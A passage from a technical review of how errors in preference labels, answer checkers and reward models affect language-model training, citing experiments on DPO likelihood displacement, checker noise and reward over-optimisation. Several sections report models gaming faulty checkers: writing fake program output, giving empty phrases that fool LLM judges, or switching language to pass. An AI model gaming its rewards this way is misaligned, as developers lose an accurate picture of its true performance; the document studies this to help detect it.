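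Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing the Delta* that weak pairs can also improve reasoning models. In one experiment, they trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of mathematical solutions in which only the chosen answer, only the rejected answer, both or neither were correct. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four cases, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal is in the quality of the reasoning, but some of the gain might come from this kind of training regardless of the labels.

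DPO on pairs of this type can also improve one skill while weakening another. In *Olmo 3*, it raised the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on a coding benchmark from 67.8 to 75.1 but lowered its score on following precise instructions from 77.9 to 75.9.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied cases where preference training lowers the probability of the chosen responses, which they call likelihood displacement. This is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, but it can be catastrophic if it goes to responses with the opposite meaning.

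Suppose a model can answer a question with "No", "Never" or "Yes", which have true values of 3, 1 and 0. Judges correctly prefer "No" to "Never", and nobody compares either with "Yes". The table shows how the model can learn from this label when each answer has its own parameter, and when a single parameter controls how negative the model's answers are. Lowering this shared parameter by one unit multiplies the probability of "Never" by $e^{-2}$, "No" by $e^{-1}$ and "Yes" by $e$, before rescaling.

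| | Before training | Separate parameters | One shared parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 70% | 82% | 32% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| "Yes" (not compared) | 20% | 14% | 67% |
| Average true value | 2.20 | 2.49 | 0.96 |

Either way, "No" goes from 7 times as likely as "Never" to 19 times as likely, and with $\beta=1$ the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. But the model with the shared parameter now usually gives the worst answer, "Yes". It had to become less negative to make "No" more likely relative to "Never", and this raised the probability of "Yes" the most. At the start of training, $g_w$ is 0.3 and $g_l$ is 1.3 (up to a shared sign), so the change in the log-probability of the chosen answer is proportional to $0.09-0.39=-0.30$.

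Razin and his co-authors saw the same thing in real models, even when they trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

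In the more worrying experiment, researchers trained two chatbots to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the chatbot and labelled a refusal as better than a response that complied. For over 70% of requests, both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

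The cause is similarity inside the model. As a language model reads a response, it computes a list of numbers at each step, the hidden embedding, from which it predicts the next piece of text. If two responses have similar embeddings, the push away from one also affects the other. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

$$\Big(\sum_k h^w_k\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_k h^l_k\Big)-\Big\|\sum_k h^w_k\Big\|^2$$

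where $h^w_k$ and $h^l_k$ are the embeddings at step $k$ of the chosen and rejected responses. This resembles the earlier condition on $g_w$ and $g_l$, with embeddings in place of gradients. In tests on groups of 512 pairs, the groups with higher scores always had larger falls in the probability of the chosen responses, while those with low scores had rises. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls.

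### Repairs since 2024

Razin et al. prevented the drop in refusals by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more did not. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen response is simpler and also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) showed a weakness in the DPO loss, which is the same whether the KL penalty covers all responses or only those in the data. The penalty on one response is proportional to $t\log t$, where $t$ is its new probability divided by its old one, and this is lowest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37. If the penalty covers only the compared responses, the best policy cuts each of them to 37% of its old probability or less, provided some other response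 has at least as high a reward.

Their replacement, SquaredPO, uses $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest when the probability doesn't change. In their experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead changes the optimiser to slow the growth of pushes away from rejected responses in directions where the loss curves sharply.

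Displacement also occurs outside DPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers can lose probability, or barely gain any, in reinforcement learning that scores several responses to a prompt against one another. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), the effect is stronger when the wrong responses resemble the correct ones or were already unlikely.

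Keeping the chosen response likely doesn't prevent every kind of harm. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an imitation term largely stopped the chosen responses from losing probability, but the model still got worse at some tasks outside its training data.

### What else the chosen responses have in common

A model can also learn from differences that have nothing to do with why one response is better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied this for datasets in which one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. If the models use bullet points in shares $p_c$ and $p_r$ of their responses, someone who looks only at bullet points can guess the label correctly with probability

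$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, this is 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce it.

Curci and his co-authors found that pairs from single combinations of models lowered OLMo2-1B's average benchmark score by 0.14 points, whereas judged responses from many models raised it by 4.8 points. Geng and colleagues had matched the results of judged data on a larger OLMo 2 model, so the method doesn't always fail. Using nine models to write the responses, without a judge, improved the average result for three of the four models tested, but the results remained well below those with judged data. This fits the explanation that the trained models learned the habits of the models that wrote the responses, although the researchers didn't test this directly by removing those habits.

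Such differences can affect behaviour that the data barely cover. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo-3-7B, DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%. Training only on pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one raised it to 35%, and reversing those labels lowered it to 0.6%.

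The labels did not favor agreement with false claims: when exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. But Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, and DPO makes a model more like the first and less like the second. Blank and colleagues couldn't fix the problem by removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs, because the signal was spread across the dataset.

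A correct label is therefore likely to improve behaviour if the model can make the chosen response more likely without also making worse ones more likely, and if quality is the main consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses. The DPO loss can't show whether these conditions hold, because it was the same for the model that usually answered "No" and the one that usually answered "Yes". Developers have to examine the trained model's responses.

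## Random and exploitable errors in reinforcement learning

As training changes a policy, its responses become less like the ones that judges compared. The fourth premise is that the signs stay right on these new responses. Researchers have tested this premise most directly in mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker replaces the judge. The checker compares an answer with a known solution, or runs a program against a set of tests, and returns a pass or a fail. Researchers can often reliably tell whether an answer in these fields is correct, so they can add errors to the checker and measure how those errors affect what the policy learns.

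### From pass or fail to comparisons

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, typically four or eight. Answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. As with other policy-gradient methods, each training step raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to its advantage.

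If two of eight answers pass, each of them has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six has −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing. The method amounts to comparing each answer with every other answer in its group, because

$$r_i-\bar r = \frac1G\sum_{j}(r_i-r_j)$$

A pass beats a fail, and two passes tie. Like comparison labels, these comparisons have a direction but no magnitude.

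### The law of motion

A checker can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance passes a bad answer, and a false rejection fails a good one. One number summarises both:

$$J = a_g - a_b$$

Here $a_g$ and $a_b$ are the shares of good and bad answers, respectively, that the checker accepts. A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1, a coin flip has 0, and a checker that is always wrong has −1. If every verdict flips with probability $\varepsilon$, then $J = 1-2\varepsilon$, which is also the factor by which flips at a constant rate shrink a preference.

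Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how such errors affect GRPO. Suppose the policy gives a bad answer with probability $p$. The checker then accepts a share $q = (1-p)a_g + p\,a_b$ of all answers, and the standard deviation of the reward is $s=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The average advantages are

$$\text{good: } \frac{a_g-q}{s} = \frac{pJ}{s}, \qquad \text{bad: } \frac{a_b-q}{s} = -\frac{(1-p)J}{s}$$

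In the simplest model, one parameter $z$ controls the choice, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A small increase in $z$ raises $\log p$ at the rate $1-p$ and lowers $\log(1-p)$ at the rate $p$. If we weight each of these by the advantage and by how often that kind of answer occurs, the average push on $z$ is

$$p(1-p)\left(-\frac{(1-p)J}{s}\right) - (1-p)\,p\,\frac{pJ}{s} = -\,p(1-p)\frac{J}{s}$$

Since $p$ changes by $p(1-p)$ for each unit of $z$, the probability of a bad answer follows the law

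$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive. If $J$ is above zero, bad answers die out, however noisy the checker is, and if $J$ is below zero, they take over. The size of $J$ affects only the speed. At $J=0.5$, Rad and his co-authors estimate, training needs roughly twice as many steps. They sum this up as "rate, not fate". (The law also implies that a policy that never gives a good answer can't learn to, because nothing changes at $p=1$.)

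They tested the law by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems without a KL penalty. Unit tests checked whether each program was correct, and they flipped these verdicts at random, independently for each program. The table shows the percentage of 594 new problems the model solved at the first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

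| $J$ | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change at zero is striking. A checker only slightly worse than a coin flip destroyed nearly all of the model's ability.

False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same $J$, and the law helps explain why. When the model gets a prompt right 13% of the time, most answers are bad, so a checker that accepts 70% of the bad ones adds a lot of random variation to the rewards. This increases $s$, and the law then gives a speed less than half that of the checker whose only errors are false rejections.

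The claim about the final outcome of training has weaker support. No run with errors caught up with the error-free run in the time available, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the runs would have ended if training had continued.

### A reward with the wrong sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of preference training to language models, describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward when the researchers reorganised their code. This would usually have led to incoherent text, but the researchers report that the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. Their instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only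 when it had finished.

Deliberate reversals have a similar effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained a Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model's performance improved steadily with correct rewards and collapsed rapidly with inverted ones.

This kind of error is at least easy to fix, because it affects every response in the same way and changing one sign in the code removes it. Errors that affect only some responses are harder to find.

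### What random errors cost

Other experiments confirm that training can withstand many random errors. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the larger Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. Each flip reversed the reward for every answer to that question, so on those questions alone, the law predicts that the model should learn to be wrong. The model presumably improved because it learned methods that work across questions, and the rewards on most questions favored the right methods.

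But the same amount of noise affects some models more than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv's experiments at a 30% flip rate. $J$ is still 0.4 at that rate, so the law predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

The Qwen results may also overstate how well training works with noisy rewards. When Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using common reasoning phrases, without checking any answers, its accuracy still peaked at 70.2%. It later fell because the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before answering. Much of the gain on this benchmark therefore doesn't depend on correct verdicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reconstruct 55% of MATH-500 problems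 from the first 60% of their text, which suggests it had seen them before. On the new arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, random rewards gave at best small and unstable gains.

Under a KL penalty, random errors lower the accuracy that training converges to, so training for longer doesn't help. If good answers earn $J$ more than bad ones on average, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of a good answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy is right half the time and $\beta=0.25$. The trained policy is then right 98% of the time with a perfect checker, but only 83% of the time if 30% of the checker's verdicts are flipped. As with constant label flips, lowering $\beta$ (here to 0.1) would recover the lost accuracy.

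In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved the corresponding result for GRPO with a KL penalty. As long as $J$ is positive, the policy ends up better than the reference policy, but always worse than it would have been without errors. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips in the paper's experiments lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Part of the drop may be due to the training set-up, which lacked the usual limit on how much one step can change a probability.

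The claim that random errors slow learning but don't change its outcome ("rate, not fate") therefore holds for long training without a KL penalty. Developers who have a fixed budget or want to keep the model close to its starting point can expect random errors to lower the final accuracy, though usually not to reverse the direction of learning.

### Why an average can mislead

The law assumes that the checker accepts all bad answers at the same rate. Suppose instead that it accepts 80% of good answers, 95% of a special kind of bad answer, and 5% of other bad answers. If the special kind makes up 5% of bad answers, the checker accepts 9.5% of bad answers overall, so $J$ is about 0.7, which was enough for substantial learning in the code experiments. But the special kind of bad answer receives a higher average reward than good answers do.

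The table shows the best policy for this checker under weaker and weaker KL penalties, if half of the reference policy's answers are good.

| $\beta$ | Good | Favoured bad kind | Other bad | Accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 45% | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 9% | 2% | 80% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% | 83% | −0.15 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 88% | −0.15 |
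| 0.025 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 94% | −0.15 |

At first the policy improves substantially, because good answers and the favoured bad kind both replace the other bad answers. Once the others are nearly gone, the remaining choice is between an answer that earns 0.80 and one that earns 0.95. $J$ falls even though the checker never changes, because $J$ is an average over the bad answers the policy currently gives, and training has changed the mix of those answers.

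Rad and colleagues allow for this in principle, since they note that $J$ can change during training and that their law gives only the direction of learning at each moment. But a developer who measures $J$ only once, before training, would have no warning of it. The fourth premise fails here even though the checker was right on about 85% of the original policy's answers.

### A controlled comparison

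In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error under the same conditions. They trained models to add and subtract long decimal numbers, a task with an exact answer, and added one error at a time to a perfect checker. Random errors depended only on whether the answer was correct, while systematic errors depended on another feature of the response, such as its format or whether it contained a certain word. The table shows how often two models answered correctly on the first attempt after training.

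| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a word typical of polite openings | 64.3% | 54.3% |
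| Accepts any response with a word typical of computer code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered performance by a few points. Accepting every response with the code-related word was disastrous, although few responses contained it at the start of training.

The two words had such different effects because the models used them differently. The models added the polite word to otherwise normal solutions, which did little damage but removed the incentive to improve, since every response now passed. With the code-related word, they wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output.

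To test this explanation, Egashira and his co-authors repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases. For each phrase, they measured how common it was before training and whether responses containing it were more or less accurate than average. Common phrases associated with inaccurate responses led to collapse. Phrases associated with accurate responses led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first. Rare phrases associated with inaccurate responses did no harm, because the model earned more reward by solving the problems and stopped using the phrases.

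Two further results show that a checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how training will turn out. The researchers took the checker that accepts answers close to the correct one and removed half of its errors, so that the only wrong answers it accepted were slightly too high in one version and slightly too low in the other. These more accurate checkers gave worse results than the original, especially for OLMo, probably because they taught the models to err consistently in one direction.

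At the other extreme, one checker rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected almost every correct answer, so $J$ was close to zero, but this only delayed learning. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers whose language the checker misidentified. A policy can get around false rejections by finding another way to give a correct answer, but false acceptances reduce its incentive to look for one.

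Whether a model exploits an error also depends on how it tended to answer before training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never used the code-related word, so it never received the false reward and trained normally. When the polite or code-related word was rewarded only half the time, the models no longer settled for it in the same way, and the code-related word delayed training only slightly. This fits the example above, in which a model settles on a bad kind of answer only if it gets more reward than solving the problem does.

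The main pattern held across three repeated runs, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. This is strong evidence that the type of error matters more than its frequency, but the researchers chose these errors because they were easy to study.

### Errors in real checkers

Gupta and Joshi found that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, often because of notation or formatting, while language models used as checkers mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.90. A language model on the same benchmark rejected 16% of correct answers and accepted 34% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.50.

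Policies find some of these errors without help. Some language models used as judges accept a response that contains only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained against such a judge ended up giving the same empty phrase 94% of the time. In another, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty responses.

The decline can also be gradual. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical questions, with a language model checking each response against a list of criteria. With a weak checker, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger checker, the score kept rising until the end of training.

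But a persistent error isn't necessarily exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors that occur naturally in MBPP, a widely used set of programming problems with about three tests per problem. These tests accept the same wrong programs every time, so the errors don't average out as random flips do. Zhang registered the main hypotheses and analyses in advance, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the problems, in five runs with the original tests and five with about 100 extra tests per problem.

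The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the model trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems. According to the statistical analysis, a gap larger than 0.75 points was unlikely. On close examination, about 48% of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones were definitely wrong. But the model already wrote such programs before training, and their share was the same at the start of training as at the end. In the most common type of error, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there seems to have been no single trick for the model to learn.

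Zhang got broadly similar results with two other models, but all three were small, and training lasted only 400 steps in the main experiment. A more capable model might learn a habit that lets it pass many weak tests, such as handling only the cases that tests usually cover.

Wrong answer keys seem to do an intermediate amount of harm. A post published by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes experiments that replaced correct solutions with a model's own mistakes. In earlier work, training on solutions thought to be entirely wrong lowered performance by only about 5%, but many of those solutions turned out to be correct. With more careful filtering, the loss was over 9%. That is substantial, but smaller than the collapse the law of motion would predict for a checker that rejects every correct answer. Perhaps the loss is limited because learning a particular wrong answer to one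 question doesn't teach a model how to get other questions wrong.

Gupta and Joshi reach the same general conclusion from their 58 studies: whether the policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They acknowledge that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematical tasks.

### Finding the errors during training

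In the example with the favoured bad answers, the checker accepts a larger share of answers in every row, even as accuracy falls from 89% to 5%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens for a checker that accepts every correct answer. If it accepts a share $P$ of all answers, and a share $h$ of the accepted ones are wrong, then accuracy is $P(1-h)$. Accuracy therefore falls while the reward rises whenever

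$$P\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{dP}{dt} > 0$$

The left side is the accuracy lost as wrong answers make up more of what the checker accepts, and the middle is the accuracy gained from accepting more answers.

Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can detect the problem from the checker's verdicts alone. Suppose the same checker is used in two worlds, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The policy gets the same rewards in both, so its training and the records of it are the same, and any alarm based on them is equally likely to go off in either world. Collecting more verdicts from the same checker doesn't help. Neither does a KL penalty, which can slow the policy down but can't identify which of its answers are wrong.

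Developers therefore need another source of information about correctness. Moya and colleagues propose auditing a sample of the accepted answers and using the results to correct each training step. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and raised accuracy. Zhang ran extra tests on the model's programs before training. This audit needed few resources, and its results predicted which problems would later reward wrong code, with a correlation of 0.80. But such an audit can find only errors that the model already makes, and in the most harmful cases a kind of answer that was rare at the start becomes much more common during training.

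Using a perfect checker occasionally can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used one for every tenth training step, the models that had stopped improving eventually came close to normal accuracy. They had to use it for every second step to prevent the collapse caused by the code-related word. Even then, the models usually kept producing the features that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine them with correct answers.

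## How a reward model with few errors can produce a bad policy

Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 responses to a prompt in the correct order, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, those that include this response, are in the wrong order, so the sign is right on 99.8% of pairs. But a policy that always picks the response with the highest score will pick the worst one.

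The harm depends on how strongly developers optimise. If every draw is equally likely to return any of the 1,000 responses, best-of-16 draws the worst one 1.6% of the time and best-of-1,000 draws it 63% of the time. Whenever the worst response is drawn, best-of-n selects it. If we measure quality by position in the true order, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, a random response averages 0.5. Best-of-n averages 0.93 at $n=16$, peaks at about 0.94 near $n=31$ and falls to 0.37 at $n=1{,}000$. A developer who tested the reward model on 300 random pairs would most likely find no errors.

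### Low error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied when a small error in a reward model guarantees a good policy. They judge a policy by its regret, the share of the possible true reward that it misses:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)=\frac{J_{\max}-J(\pi)}{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average true reward, and $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the averages of the best and worst possible policies. Regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. In the running example with true values of 0, 1 and 3, a policy that averages 2.65 has a regret of 0.12.

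The error $\varepsilon$ of a reward model is the average gap between learned and true reward, as a fraction of the range of true rewards. The average is over $D$, the distribution of the training data. If $D$ gives every possible output some probability, then a low enough error guarantees regret below any limit $L$ the developer chooses. For responses to a single prompt, the condition simplifies to

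$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{\sqrt2}\,\min_y D(y)$$

The rarer the rarest response is, therefore, the smaller the error must be. With 1,000 equally common responses, keeping regret below 0.5 requires an error below 0.035%. The reward model in the opening example can have an error of only 0.1%, yet the policy that maximises its score has a regret of 1. A language model can produce responses far rarer than one in a thousand, so no realistic amount of training would make the error small enough.

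The negative result starts with a fixed error level, $\varepsilon$. Suppose some bad policy uses only outputs that together have a probability below $\varepsilon$ in the training data. A reward model can then give those outputs the highest scores, be exactly right about everything else and still have an error below $\varepsilon$. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that answers dangerous requests with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data would contain almost no such answers, so a reward model could overrate them while barely lowering its measured accuracy. Developers could collect data on that style, but other styles would remain uncovered. If there are 100 harmful styles with no outputs in common, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less, whatever the developers collect.

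KL-regularised training makes this failure harder to produce but doesn't rule it out. Fluri and colleagues proved that a low enough error guarantees a better policy than the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already optimal under the penalty. But they also proved that regret can be high when the comparisons come from the reference policy, if every prompt has some bad response that this policy gives rarely enough. Suppose it gives a harmful response one time in a million. A dataset of 100,000 pairs would probably contain no example of that response, so no label would keep its score low. With $\beta=0.1$, a score 1.4 points above the rest is enough for the trained policy to give that response half the time.

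Capping the scores helps. If they must lie between 0 and $S$, the formula for the best policy implies that no response becomes more than $e^{S/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference policy. With $S=5$ and $\beta=1$ this factor is 148, so the one-in-a-million response stays below 0.02%. But if many rare harmful styles add up to 1% of the reference policy's responses, the same factor could make them the majority.

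These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can fit the data, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri describes them as only weak evidence about the methods in use.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Researchers call it over-optimisation when the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. To avoid the cost of human labels, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models, and they then optimised against those. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, true quality followed

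$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and vary with the reward model. With best-of-n, quality peaks at $d=a/2b$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

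The gold model always labelled the better response as better, so the training data contained no wrong labels. Every wrong sign arose when a reward model scored responses it had not seen. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits DPO and similar methods.

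How far can developers safely optimise with a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for the case where true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain in true value}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the maximum KL divergence allowed between the policy and its starting point, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of responses that could answer a given prompt. The first limit comes from the policy, which must move away from its starting point to favour very good responses. The second comes from the data. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of which could answer the prompt, and the best of that many normally distributed values is only a limited distance above the average. Once $K$ is well above $\log(pM)$,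 further optimisation can't raise the limit but still risks exploiting errors. More data raises the limit slowly, since doubling the gain requires quadrupling the logarithm, which means going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a trillion.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true quality achieved, while $\log M$ explained 99.0% and $\sqrt M$ only 80%. The trend persisted when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, which is further evidence that random errors mostly increase the amount of data needed. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they don't cover everything that can go wrong when training changes the model itself.

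Reinforcement learning can also raise a learned score without improving quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports training a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The score rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. This reward was easy to exploit, though, because it didn't measure correctness.

Over-optimisation seems to be less common when developers select among only a few dozen responses. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, examined 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was less accurate than the average response, and all six involved writing Python programs. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at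 best-of-32. With three others, selecting by score reduced accuracy from the start, and the loss reached 17 points.

Their analysis explains why ordinary accuracy can miss such failures. If $Q(u)$ is the average true value of responses at quantile $u$ of the scores, where 1 is the top, then best-of-n has an average true value of

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

At $n=64$, the top 1% of scores gets 47% of the weight. $V$ can fall as $n$ grows only if $Q$ decreases somewhere, and a fault confined to the top fraction $\delta$ has little effect until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$. In the opening example, $\delta$ is one in a thousand. In practice, however, a reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs was almost as good as a measure of the top scores at predicting which combinations would fail. Reward models that are nearly perfect except at the top may therefore be rarer than the theory might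 suggest, at least within the first 32 responses.

### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

Even if errors in the scores are random, their effect under strong optimisation depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half of all responses are right, with a true value of 1, and half are wrong, with a true value of 0. The reward model adds an independent random error to each value. A response with an extreme score $s$ is then either right with an error of $s-1$ or wrong with an error of $s$. The relative probability of these two errors determines how strongly the score indicates that the response is right. The table gives the limits for best-of-n as $n$ grows, which follow from a theorem by Gui and colleagues.

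| Distribution of errors (scale 1) | How much likelier an error of $s-1$ is than one of $s$, for large $s$ | Accuracy of best-of-n in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Grows without limit | 100% |
| Laplace | 2.7 times | 73% |
| Student's t | Hardly at all | 50% |

More optimisation keeps helping when the reward model's errors are normally distributed. If the errors instead follow a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, best-of-n helps at first, but as n grows it ends up selecting the response whose reward was most overestimated, and accuracy returns to that of a random response.

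Accuracy can fall below that level if the errors are larger for bad responses. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, the reward model correctly ranks 67% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. But nearly all of the highest scores go to wrong answers, so the accuracy of best-of-n tends to zero as n grows.

For KL-regularised training, heavy tails are worse still. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, define an error $X$ as heavy-tailed if $e^{tx}P(X>x)$ goes to infinity as $x$ grows, for every positive $t$. They proved that a policy can then reach any average score while staying as close as it likes to the reference policy, with no gain in true value. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

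The policy does this by giving overrated responses only a tiny fraction of the time. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$ for large $x$, so errors above a million occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that gives such responses once in every 100,000 raises its average score by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence is less than 0.0002. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, raising their average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. Kwa and his co-authors proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

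Best-of-n is safer in this respect because it can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

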